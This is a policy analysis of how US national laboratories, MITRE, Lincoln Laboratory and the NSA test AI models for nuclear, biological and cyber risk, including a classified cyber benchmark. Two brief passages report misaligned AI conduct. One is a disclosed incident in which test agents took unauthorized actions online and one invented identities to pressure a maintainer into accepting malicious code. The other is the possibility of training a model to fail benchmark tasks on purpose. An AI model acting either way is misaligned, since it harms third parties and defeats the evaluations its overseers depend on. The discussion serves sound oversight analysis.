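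In the WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan* (Gault, 2025), Oliver Stephenson, an AI expert at the Federation of American Scientists, objected to the secrecy. Stephenson wanted Anthropic to give more detail about the risk it had in mind, and warned that classification requires a lot of trust in people whose decisions outsiders can't see.

Anthropic and NNSA have a partial excuse on the first point, because a precise account of how a chatbot could help a bomb maker would itself help bomb makers. They could still say whether they worry more about a terrorist group or a hostile state while revealing very little.

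NNSA wrote the indicators, supplied the example prompts and checked the labels. The 96.2% therefore measures how well the classifier agrees with NNSA, and if NNSA has overlooked some route to a weapon, the test probably omits it too. Classified programs can address this problem by having a rival laboratory review the work, as Los Alamos did with Livermore's X-ray laser. One laboratory could write the indicators and another could try to get past them, and only the score would need to be public. NNSA may have done this, but neither it nor Anthropic has said so.

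### Ten beginners and a chatbot

Biological weapons require much less than nuclear weapons, which depend on rare materials that governments can control, because living things copy themselves and the equipment is common. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) therefore treat practical skill as one of the main barriers for a beginner, and they wanted to know how much a chatbot lowers it. "Uplift" usually means the extra ability that a person gets from AI.

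OpenAI had already found that GPT-4 gave people a "mild uplift" in finding information that could help create a biological threat, but only on written tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024). When OpenAI (2024) announced its project with Los Alamos that July, it pointed out that describing a laboratory technique is much easier than carrying it out correctly with real samples. The plan was to test whether GPT-4o, which could listen, talk and look through a camera, helped both experts and beginners with safe tasks that resemble more dangerous ones.

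In the study's early trials, people found the voice and video distracting and mostly relied on the text. The model also repeatedly gave them instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The team switched to o1, a text-based reasoning model, which seemed to fix this, though people complained that its long answers slowed them down. The published results cover only beginners.

Ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of laboratory biology took part. The team randomly assigned five to use o1 and the internet, and five to use the internet alone. Each had to insert a piece of DNA into *E. coli*, grow the bacteria, and get them to make proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more. An instrument then checked the samples for proinsulin.

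| Result | o1 and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Proinsulin confirmed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The first row is weak evidence that o1 helped, because it describes only ten people, four of whom finished on the first attempt. If o1 had made no difference, at least three of those four would still have been in the o1 group by chance about 26% of the time. By the end, the number who had finished differed by only one between the groups. Experts also gave hints to people who got stuck, which probably helped the weaker participants in both groups and made any real difference harder to see.

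Romero-Severson and colleagues call their results consistent with uplift but too few to prove it. They also acknowledge that the task was too easy, because most people without AI could do it too. Their paper is a better guide than Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), which came out five months earlier and made the stronger claim that the findings showed ways in which AI can improve a beginner's skills.

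Larger studies from outside the laboratories have had mixed results. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial with models from mid-2025. Access to AI did not make people significantly more likely to complete all three core tasks, though there were signs that it helped modestly with individual ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that beginners with AI did much better on computer-based biology tasks than beginners with only the internet. Chatbots seem to have helped people more with computer tasks than with hands-on work, at least with the models of that time.

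Those models are now old. The Los Alamos paper appeared in December 2025, about a year after o1 and four months after GPT-5. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like this take weeks or months and can't cover every new release. They suggest running a few large studies, using them to find exactly where AI helps a beginner, and turning those points into quick tests for later models.

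Developers have meanwhile moved on to the harder question of whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed them up. Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's safety claims for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's own assessment of that model focused on the harder question. The experts whom Los Alamos originally planned to include would be useful in answering it.

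Little or nothing had to cross the classification boundary for this study. The participants worked in an ordinary biology laboratory with a commercial model and open websites. Los Alamos paid for the work from its own research budget, and OpenAI supplied the models and technical advice. Classified knowledge may have helped in choosing a task that resembles something worrying, but the paper's arguments for the choice are general ones that any biologist could follow. A university or nonprofit could have run the same study, and Active Site ran a larger trial. An institution that does both open and classified work has a clearer advantage when the comparison itself is secret, such as when judging whether a model's advice matches what the government knows about a foreign weapons program.

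Outside groups also contribute to developers' own biology tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, credits the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, with contributing to a virology test.

### The government's task force

The work with Anthropic and OpenAI began as separate deals, each between one developer and one part of the nuclear weapons complex. In 2024 the government started to build a more general arrangement. The Department of Energy (2024) signed a memorandum with the Commerce Department on AI safety that covered NNSA and set out Energy's ability to test models for national security threats. In October President Biden told Energy and other agencies to test AI in classified settings. On November 20, Commerce's AI Safety Institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce.

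The first members of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's taskforce came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. They included the National Security Agency and ten Department of Energy national laboratories. The members were to develop new tests, assess risks together and red team models for nuclear, chemical, biological and other dangers. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Washington State, sent a psychologist who works on AI literacy and the leader of its generative AI research (PNNL, 2024). Both came from the laboratory's general AI program, which suggests that some of the people who test models for security risks come from open research.

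In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept the task force, which had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026. That month the center signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can find out what the model can do, not just how well it refuses.

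The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. If a developer submits an unreleased model for such a test, cleared testers have it before the public does, so the transfer lag is negative. A test should also be easier to set up than a lasting installation such as o3 on Venado. Experts from across the government send feedback through the task force. The public announcement doesn't specify what they may tell a developer about a classified test, but NNSA's list of indicators shows one way to give that feedback.

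Hybrid institutions should be judged against an alternative in which a civilian center deals with the companies and agencies with secrets supply the knowledge. The task force comes close to this arrangement, but it needed ten national laboratories, which suggests that such a partnership still depends on institutions that do both open and classified work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that cyber testing has partly gone elsewhere, since an executive order in June 2026 gave the director of the National Security Agency the job of deciding which models cross a classified threshold.

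The center at the middle of this work now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April 2026 it hired a director who lasted only days, and the next one resigned after a few months. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear this could lead the center to soften its findings to suit the technology industry, while others think it could bring it more money and influence.

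By August the center had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress had begun to ask why. The laboratories' experts may still be finding faults and reporting them to the developers, but outsiders can no longer read even the unclassified results.

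## What do MITRE, Lincoln Laboratory and other defense centers share?

MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory share catalogues, software, research papers and quantum chips with outsiders, but little of this seems to have started out secret. MITRE compiled its best-known catalogue, which lists hackers' methods, mostly from public reports. Lincoln Laboratory's best-documented AI papers come from a program that does its research openly. These centers also say that outside research improves their secret work, which is plausible but much harder to confirm.

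### From a spreadsheet to a standard

In 2010 MITRE turned part of its office network into a laboratory for detecting hackers. Security experts were beginning to accept that they couldn't keep every intruder out, according to Route Fifty's *MITRE's ATT&CK finds a home in the cybersecurity community* (2017), so MITRE studied what attackers do once inside. In its exercises, a red team attacked the network and a blue team tried to detect the attack.

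At a 2013 exercise in Fort Meade, Maryland, observers noticed that the red team wasn't behaving like real hackers. They asked it to change its tactics but had no common vocabulary to explain how. In Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital*, Adam Pennington says the observers had both teams work from real attacks instead and finished with a basic Excel spreadsheet.

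The spreadsheet grew into a catalogue called ATT&CK. Its first version dates from September 2013, and its public release in May 2015 had 96 techniques under nine tactics (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, *MITRE ATT&CK*). A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as getting passwords, and a technique is a way to achieve it, such as copying them from a computer that stores them.

This level of detail is useful to defenders because attackers can replace a piece of malware in a day but tend to keep their methods. It also makes the catalogue easier to publish, because describing a technique doesn't identify the victim of an attack or show how anyone found out about it.

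Strom and colleagues say that the vast majority of known attacks never become public. MITRE can still use evidence about them, because it can often separate the technique from the sensitive details. Sometimes public sources already describe a technique, and a private source confirms that attackers use it. In other cases, the source or the method of collection is too sensitive for anyone to report the attack properly, and MITRE decides whether to believe the source, a decision outsiders can't check.

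The private evidence could be secret intelligence or a company's confidential report on a break-in. MITRE's rules don't distinguish between them, so outsiders can't tell how much ATT&CK draws on classified work. It may not be much, because the main source is public reporting on threats and incidents, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

A security company could have compiled a list like ATT&CK from the same reports. But MITRE had a network to experiment on, several years of steady support from its own cybersecurity research program (MITRE, 2017), and no security product to sell. Companies would probably have been slower to adopt a competitor's list, since the competitor could favor the techniques its own product detected. ATT&CK is therefore good evidence for the rule that keeps these centers out of commercial competition, but weaker evidence that doing open and secret work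 together helps either kind.

MITRE extended ATT&CK to Mac, Linux and mobile devices in 2017, to cloud services in 2019 and to industrial control systems in 2020. Much of the new material comes from outside contributors. The first version mostly covered information theft. MITRE added a tactic for destructive attacks only in 2019, after ransomware had become a serious problem.

Security companies were building ATT&CK into their products by 2017. The US government's cybersecurity agency and its counterparts abroad now routinely use the catalogue's reference codes in public warnings. Anyone can use ATT&CK for free, so there is no reliable count of users.

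The catalogue is widely used, but some buyers and sellers misuse it as a checklist. Strom and colleagues warn that covering every technique is unrealistic. Looking up a computer's network settings, for example, is a listed technique, but people also do it to fix an internet connection, so raising an alarm every time would overwhelm defenders with false alerts.

### A second catalogue, for attacks on AI

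MITRE's ATLAS lists attacks on AI systems, such as planting false examples in a model's training data or hiding instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read. MITRE modeled it on ATT&CK. It grew out of a table of attacks on machine learning that MITRE, Microsoft and several other organizations released in 2020, so companies were involved from the beginning.

The May 2026 edition of ATLAS has 16 tactics and 101 techniques, according to a data file from MITRE (2026). *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, from the security training company EC-Council, gives totals of 178 techniques and 68 case studies of attacks. Its technique count is probably higher because it includes the more specific versions of each technique.

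In May 2026, MITRE (2026) reported that the Secure AI project had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, focusing on language models and AI agents. If EC-Council's totals include these additions, the project helped add about a quarter of the techniques and more than a quarter of the case studies.

There is less evidence about who uses ATLAS. A MITRE fact sheet quotes Microsoft calling it "the de facto Rosetta Stone" for AI security, but Microsoft helped build it. The catalogue also depends on what people are willing to disclose. Frontier developers and government testers presumably know of attacks they have not made public, and users can't tell how many are missing.

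### Why MIT keeps secret research off campus

MIT's first big secret laboratory, the Radiation Laboratory, was on its campus. Nearly 4,000 people there developed more than 100 radar systems and devices during the Second World War. When the war ended, the staff wrote up what they had learned in 28 volumes, which became standard textbooks for a generation of engineers. This is one of the clearest cases of secret research reaching the public, and it required both the end of the war and a deliberate effort to record the work.

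MIT's *In the Public Interest* (2002), a faculty committee's report on secrecy, describes how MIT separated Lincoln Laboratory from its campus. When MIT founded Lincoln in 1951 to work on air defense, its president, James Killian, didn't want classified research on the Cambridge campus, which was also short of space. Lincoln got its own site near an air base outside Boston. Some classified work continued on campus during the 1960s.

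The separation therefore did not begin with the protests of 1969, which were more about weapons than secrecy. On March 4, during the Vietnam War, MIT professors and students stopped their research for a day to protest the military uses of science. MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a panel to review Lincoln and the Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for missiles and the Apollo spacecraft. The panel wanted both laboratories to do more civilian work, reduce the barriers that secrecy created, and interact more with students.

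In October more than 95% of voting faculty members chose to keep the two laboratories for the time being, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Professors Vote to Maintain Tie With Defense* (1969). But MIT's governing board barred new work on weapons meant for actual use. The Instrumentation Laboratory couldn't easily comply with that rule, and in May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT would give up the laboratory. It became the independent Draper Laboratory in 1973. MIT kept Lincoln because it did broader research.

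From 1975, any classified project on campus needed the provost's approval, and by 2002 no provost had given it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the faculty committee considered relaxing this policy but instead recommended a complete ban. Secret research would have divided the campus between people who could enter certain rooms and people who could not, including foreign students and visitors. Department heads would have needed clearances to judge their own professors' work. The government might have classified a student's thesis after years of work.

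The committee still wanted professors to advise on classified programs elsewhere, because such programs can get worse if no qualified outsider examines them. It suggested that professors do their classified work at Lincoln or Draper.

Draper Laboratory, which separated from MIT, can be roughly compared with Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT kept. In 2002 Draper was still supporting 50 to 60 MIT graduate students, and it gave universities about $2 million a year for research, 85% of it to MIT. Professors also went there to read classified documents. The separation didn't end the exchange, though it must have helped that Draper stayed near the campus and many of its staff knew people there. Judging which arrangement works better would require similar figures for Lincoln.

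### What Lincoln Laboratory publishes and withholds

About 4,500 people work at Lincoln, according to MIT's *Lincoln Laboratory*. Its Air Force contract, worth up to $12.2 billion, runs until March 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *MIT Books $12.2B Air Force Contract for Lincoln Lab R&D Center Operation*.

Lincoln Laboratory's main link with the MIT campus in AI is the AI Accelerator, which the Air Force and MIT set up in 2019. Air Force staff work with MIT professors, students and Lincoln researchers on the same projects. Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's director of the program, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that every project had to be useful to both the military and society. That rule is probably a large part of why the program is so open, since it steers researchers away from problems that would soon become classified.

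*Accelerating Into the Future* reports that the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator had produced nearly 500 papers by May 2024, and that other papers had cited them more than 8,000 times. That is an average of more than 16 citations each, so other researchers evidently found the work useful. These are the program's own figures. They cover everyone in it, so they don't show how many of the papers had authors from Lincoln Laboratory.

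Some of the research also reached the Air Force. Four flying squadrons tried a program that recommends schedules for aircrews, and another project helped an air operations center search and analyze its chat messages. Researchers showed that an aircraft can navigate by the Earth's magnetic field, which would be useful if an enemy jammed GPS. These are documented cases of open research helping the military, although they don't show whether the research helped Lincoln's own classified projects.

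The arrangement gives campus researchers some computing power. Lincoln's TX-GAIN supercomputer, which began operating in the summer of 2025, has more than 600 NVIDIA chips and a peak speed of two "AI exaflops", according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. That figure assumes the low precision that AI can tolerate, so it isn't comparable with El Capitan's 2.79 exaflops. Lincoln describes TX-GAIN as the most powerful AI supercomputer at any American university. Its staff use it to model proteins for biological defense, study radar signals and fill gaps in weather data, and joint projects with the campus, including the AI Accelerator, use it too. The laboratory has not said whether any classified work runs on the same machine.

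Working with Lincoln can subject professors' open research to government review. In 2002 Lincoln's contract required government approval before it released any information to the public, even unclassified information. Its papers still carry a notice of approval for public release. The faculty committee warned that a professor who worked with Lincoln staff might have to submit papers for the same review, even if Lincoln wasn't paying for the research.

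Most of MIT Lincoln Laboratory's technology goes to the military and its suppliers. The Department of War provided 94% of the laboratory's funding in fiscal 2025, according to the laboratory's *2025 Impact Report* (2026), which also tallies how technology left the laboratory that year.

| Route | Number | Who gets the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers that the government directed | 55 | Government sponsors and their contractors |
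| Small business research awards | 32 | Small companies |
| Open-source software projects | 22 | Anyone |
| Cooperative research agreements | 15 | Partner companies |
| Licenses and other commercial deals | 9 | Companies |

Only the open-source projects, about one in six, are free for anyone to use. Lincoln also received 32 patents, which anyone can read. A count like this doesn't measure importance, since one good program may matter more than 20 minor ones.

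Sometimes a sponsor wants the public to have a tool. One government agency asked Lincoln Laboratory to release Igloo, a program that lets people test the security of a router or camera without having the device. The agency gained partners who could apply the program to new problems and improve it.

Software for training AI to recognize missiles had a much smaller audience. Lincoln had collected data on hundreds of missile threats in the Middle East and used it to write the software, which generates artificial radar signatures. AI systems can train on these without data from more missiles. The software serves a similar purpose to the weapons laboratories' surrogate problems, but Lincoln gave it to the Missile Defense Agency and industry partners. A public version might have helped an enemy learn what American radars are designed to detect.

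Lincoln also makes experimental quantum chips for universities and other institutions with federal research money. The Laboratory for Physical Sciences, a research center supported by the National Security Agency, pays for the service. Lincoln has delivered more than 400 devices to over 30 research groups, which have used them in about 20 publications. Few universities could afford the equipment to make such chips, so the service helps open research, and Lincoln can provide it without revealing secrets.

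### MITRE's shared computer and new AI centers

MITRE also runs the Federal AI Sandbox, a supercomputer for government agencies that want to try AI. It opened in late 2024 in Ashburn, Virginia, with 248 NVIDIA H100 chips. MITRE (2026) says all its federal sponsors may use it and that it is approved for controlled unclassified information. That approval doesn't cover classified data. Early projects included weather forecasting, simplifying government benefits and defending power and water systems.

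The sandbox saves each agency from buying its own machine, but it is less clear whether agencies learn anything from one another by sharing it. NVIDIA describes MITRE as a bridge between government and industry that both trust with competitive data, but NVIDIA supplied the chips and has a reason to praise its customer. A list of models or datasets that one organization built on the sandbox and another later used would be better evidence.

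In December 2025 NIST announced $20 million for two AI centers with MITRE, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from hackers. According to MITRE (2025), it will operate both, working with NIST's experts, companies and universities. In August 2026 NIST described them as two-year projects. The manufacturing center has started with drones for civilian and military use, and its goal is to increase production tenfold in that time. The other center is developing AI agents that detect and remedy cyberattacks very quickly.

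NIST wants companies to adopt the results, so the centers should eventually share a lot, but so far the public record is mostly plans. MITRE's experience with ATT&CK gives some reason for optimism about the cybersecurity center. It is less relevant to drone manufacturing, where companies want to keep their designs and production methods from competitors.

Public catalogues also need continued funding. In April 2025 MITRE's federal contract to run CVE, an older public list of software flaws, came within a day of expiring before the government extended it. Security teams around the world depend on CVE, but few had any say in the decision to fund it. MITRE also laid off several hundred employees that year after losing government contracts. There is no clear sign that this reduced what it shares about attacks on AI, since ATLAS grew quickly in the following year.

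### Does knowledge travel both ways?

The public catalogues, papers and programs that come out of these centers are easy to document, but it is much harder to find a specific idea that began in their classified work and later reached open work. ATT&CK may contain some such ideas, drawn from its non-public sources. People who have worked on secret problems may also choose better open problems without revealing any secrets, but this leaves almost no trace.

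Some evidence suggests that work also moves in the opposite direction, from early, flexible research into secret projects. Lincoln says that 30% of its sponsored programs each year can be traced to research it began with separate money for new ideas, and that the military acquires some of the resulting technology "at a classified level". Lincoln doesn't say how much of that early research was open, or how many of the later programs were secret.

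By contrast, the cryptology centers that the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) runs for the National Security Agency in La Jolla, Princeton and Bowie, Maryland, share very little. They have good reason, because if they published a way to break a code, the code's users would switch to another one.

IDA's *Center for Communications and Computing* nevertheless lists "ongoing engagement with the broader research community" as one of four pillars of the centers' success. According to this description, the pillars let the centers take full advantage of academic and commercial advances. Neither it nor the longer description in IDA's *About CCC* names a paper, a university partner or a discovery that came from outside.

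The claim could easily be true. Most of the researchers have doctorates, and they can read any mathematics journal. IDA says the Princeton center also runs an intensive summer program on applied mathematical problems. Lincoln's laser guide star team kept up with astronomers in much the same way.

If IDA's account is right, a secret center can learn much from open research while contributing little to it. That would weaken the case for hybrids, because the classified side could get many of the same ideas from journals and new employees without an open laboratory alongside it. The classified side would still lack the help that outsiders give when they can see and use an institution's work, as ATT&CK's contributors do.

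## Should research centers judge AI models' cyber capabilities?

The National Security Agency uses a secret test to decide which AI models are dangerously good at hacking. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that four federally funded research centers check this work. The centers could probably find mistakes that nobody else outside the government can see. But they depend much more on the government than on AI companies, and most of what they found would stay secret too.

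### What the order set up

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for AI models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, and the government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

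The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These might be power grid operators or banks that want to fix their security weaknesses before hackers get a similar model. The public may have to wait longer, since the 30 days come before this limited release.

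The order gives nobody the power to require a license or permit for a new model, and handing over a model is optional. But developers can't opt out of the label. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that the NSA assigns it using a benchmark developers can't see or contest.

The testing section doesn't name the Department of Energy or any research center, though the department's laboratories already help test models for nuclear and biological danger. The section allows coordination with "other agencies, as appropriate", so the department and the centers could still take part. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order doesn't make clear which organizations should do technical work such as building the benchmark. The order also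 relies on existing budgets.

CISA, one of the three agencies in charge, has lost about a third of its staff since 2025, according to the security think tank CNAS (2026). The president's 2027 budget would cut its funding by a further $707 million. The NSA probably has to do most of the technical work itself or find help.

### How the program has worked since August

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline and went through it with companies on August 4. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Two days later, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies there had agreed to the arrangement. The White House did not publish the framework, and Conner (2026) was still asking in mid-October, in *The Many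 Open Questions*, which models it covers.

Most of what is known comes from people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. The government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and log who does. Officials from several offices would take part in the review.

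The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wants the whole world to adopt American open models and thinks regulation would stifle the industry and be out of date within 48 hours, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). He may be right about how slowly rules change, but testing before release is most valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous.

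On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." He did not say which companies were taking part in the pre-release program or whether any had handed over an unreleased model, and his remarks didn't show that the program was fully working. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* noted that "access" could mean using a company's own service, running a copy on government computers or testing classified networks with a model.

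By December the NSA was clearly doing more than making requests. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He doesn't name these models or say whether the benchmark played a part. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had also told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, but it is unclear whether all of them did.

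The program looks more like licensing than the order's text suggests. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an involuntary licensing system in June, when OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few companies at the government's request. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later reached much the same conclusion. If they are right, an error in the benchmark could harm a company far more than a month's wait would.

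The Commerce Department's AI testing center still has a role. The companies took their news about encryption to the center as well as to the NSA. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency able to red team the top models, which seems too strong given that the center has done dozens of evaluations. But the center has lost influence. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department were already disagreeing in May over who should test models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Soon after Trump signed the order, officials told the center to pause its public reports while they carried it out, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

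There is no public evidence that any of the four proposed research centers is involved in the program. One or more could be helping in secret, since all four do classified work for the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA.

### What a secret benchmark gains and loses

A cyber benchmark is usually a set of tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a practice network. If the tasks and solutions are public, later models may learn them in training and score well without being better hackers. A developer could also train a model to fail those particular tasks, so that it scores below the threshold but is just as dangerous. Keeping the tasks from the developer prevents both.

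Secrecy also keeps information from hostile governments. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy criticizes the order but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect (Hickok, 2026). Some tasks might use real flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing those would help hackers directly.

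Only this second advantage requires classification. A tester can keep models from training on a benchmark by not publishing it, as Scale AI does with its chemistry questions. Classification also makes the test harder to run. If an NSA employee typed a classified task into a company's ordinary chatbot, the task would end up on the company's computers, so the agency presumably needs a copy of the model on a classified network.

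The main loss is that few people can find the benchmark's errors. A task might be impossible because of a bug, or have an accidental shortcut that makes it far too easy. The rules for scoring can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a certain break-in each time it tries. If the testers allow one attempt, it will usually fail. A hacker who lets it try 20 times, with each attempt independent of the others, will succeed at least once with probability

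1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

The same model could fall well below or well above the threshold, depending on how many attempts the test allows. Researchers can argue about the right number for a public benchmark, but they don't know how many the NSA allows. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, similarly complains that a hidden evaluation doesn't help outsiders tell an implementation error from a problem with the model.

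Testers also learn from one another's accidents. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent invented online identities and used them to try to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Other testers could read about this and tighten their own controls, whereas they might never hear of a similar accident in a classified test. The accidents are also a good reason to test hacking skills on isolated networks, which classified facilities already have.

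### Four centers as outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Department of Defense to designate qualified research centers as third-party assessors. It suggests MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already know the agencies involved. Cleared officials would still make the final decision.

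Its main complaint is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The order doesn't clearly give the director both jobs. It has all three agencies determine the threshold, then gives "such a determination" to the director, which could mean the threshold or only the decision about each model. IAPS, an AI policy institute, describes the director's job as deciding which models are covered. Either way, the NSA would have great influence over the threshold, so the complaint still has merit.

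The proposal compares its division of labor to FedRAMP, in which outside assessors examine a cloud service and officials then authorize it. But FedRAMP's requirements are public, so a cloud company can see which ones it failed and dispute the result, while few people could read the standard the research centers would apply. The research centers would avoid one problem with FedRAMP, which is that the cloud company usually hires the assessor, giving the assessor some reason to please it.

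The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Publishing them seems easier than adding assessors and would reveal nothing about the benchmark. A hospital or water company could then learn how to qualify for early access.

### Independent of companies, but not of the government

The centers have a strong claim to independence from AI companies. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from developers and gain nothing if a particular model avoids the label. MITRE did build its catalogue of attacks on AI with Microsoft's help, but that is a much weaker tie than a private testing firm has to a developer that pays it.

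Their independence from the government is far more doubtful. All four have sponsors inside the Department of Defense, and the sponsor of IDA's center is the NSA. The center's staff would be checking the work of the agency that pays them and decides, at least every five years, whether to renew their agreement. MITRE has the same problem with CISA, which nearly let MITRE's contract for the CVE list lapse in 2025. Five-year agreements give the centers some protection, because a sponsor can't easily drop a whole institution over one unwelcome report. Still, a manager who has to secure next year's funding might soften a report's wording.

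The NSA also has its own reasons to want models. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency is using versions of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defenses of military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A lower threshold would bring more models into the program and give the NSA early access to more of them. There is no evidence that the agency set the threshold for this reason. But it is in effect judging models that it also wants to use, and an assessor that works for the NSA may not notice a bias it shares with the agency.

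IDA's center employs mathematicians who work on codes for the NSA, so it may be the best qualified of the four to judge whether a model could break encryption, but it is also the least independent of the NSA. IDA's mathematicians could advise on encryption while a center with a different direct sponsor, such as the Software Engineering Institute, writes the assessment.

Another option is to create a center outside the Department of Defense. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one sponsored by the Commerce Department, whose work would include measuring and evaluating AI models. Its budget would not depend on the NSA. However, it would need time to hire staff, get them cleared and build secure rooms, while the existing centers already have cleared staff and secure rooms. Commerce sponsorship also wouldn't guarantee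 that it could report its findings freely, since officials suppressed the reports of the department's existing testing center.

### Fitting another check into 30 days

The Federation admits that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but calls this manageable because the centers already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. This argument addresses the expense better than the time. Even the staff aren't really available, since the Pentagon already asks for far more of these centers' time than Congress allows it to use.

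Thirty days may be too short even without an assessor. The Congressional Research Service says one possible weakness of the program is that the review could be too brief to find the risks. For example, if the NSA needed three weeks and a research center then needed two, the review would take 35 days and exceed the limit. If they worked at the same time, they could finish in 21 days, but more people would need access to an unreleased model, which would raise the risk of a leak.

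Much of the checking could happen outside the window. The Federation calls the centers assessors of "evaluation standards", which could mean examining the benchmark rather than every model tested on it. A center could look for broken tasks and bad scoring rules at any time, using models that are already public, and would need to repeat this only when the benchmark changed. It could also join in testing a few new models to see whether its scores agreed with the NSA's.

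Developers can also ask for a decision while a model is in development, before the 30 days start. This may be less helpful than it seems, since officials at the August meeting encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, presumably because late training can change what a model does.

A week's delay would not be extraordinary in this industry. In November Anthropic postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its protections, and its chief executive said the wait could be longer if they weren't good enough by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). But Anthropic chose that delay and can end it. A company facing a longer government review might leave the voluntary program, particularly if its competitors had never joined.

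### What secret scrutiny can achieve

An assessor with a security clearance could make the NSA's decisions more accurate, which is worthwhile even if the public would find them no easier to judge. But Livermore's X-ray laser showed that cleared rivals can find a flaw and the officials funding the project may still not hear about it.

The same could happen here if assessors reported only to the NSA. Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Sending every serious disagreement between an assessor and the NSA to the congressional intelligence committees would partly fix this while keeping the benchmark secret. That would probably do more good than hiring a second or third center.

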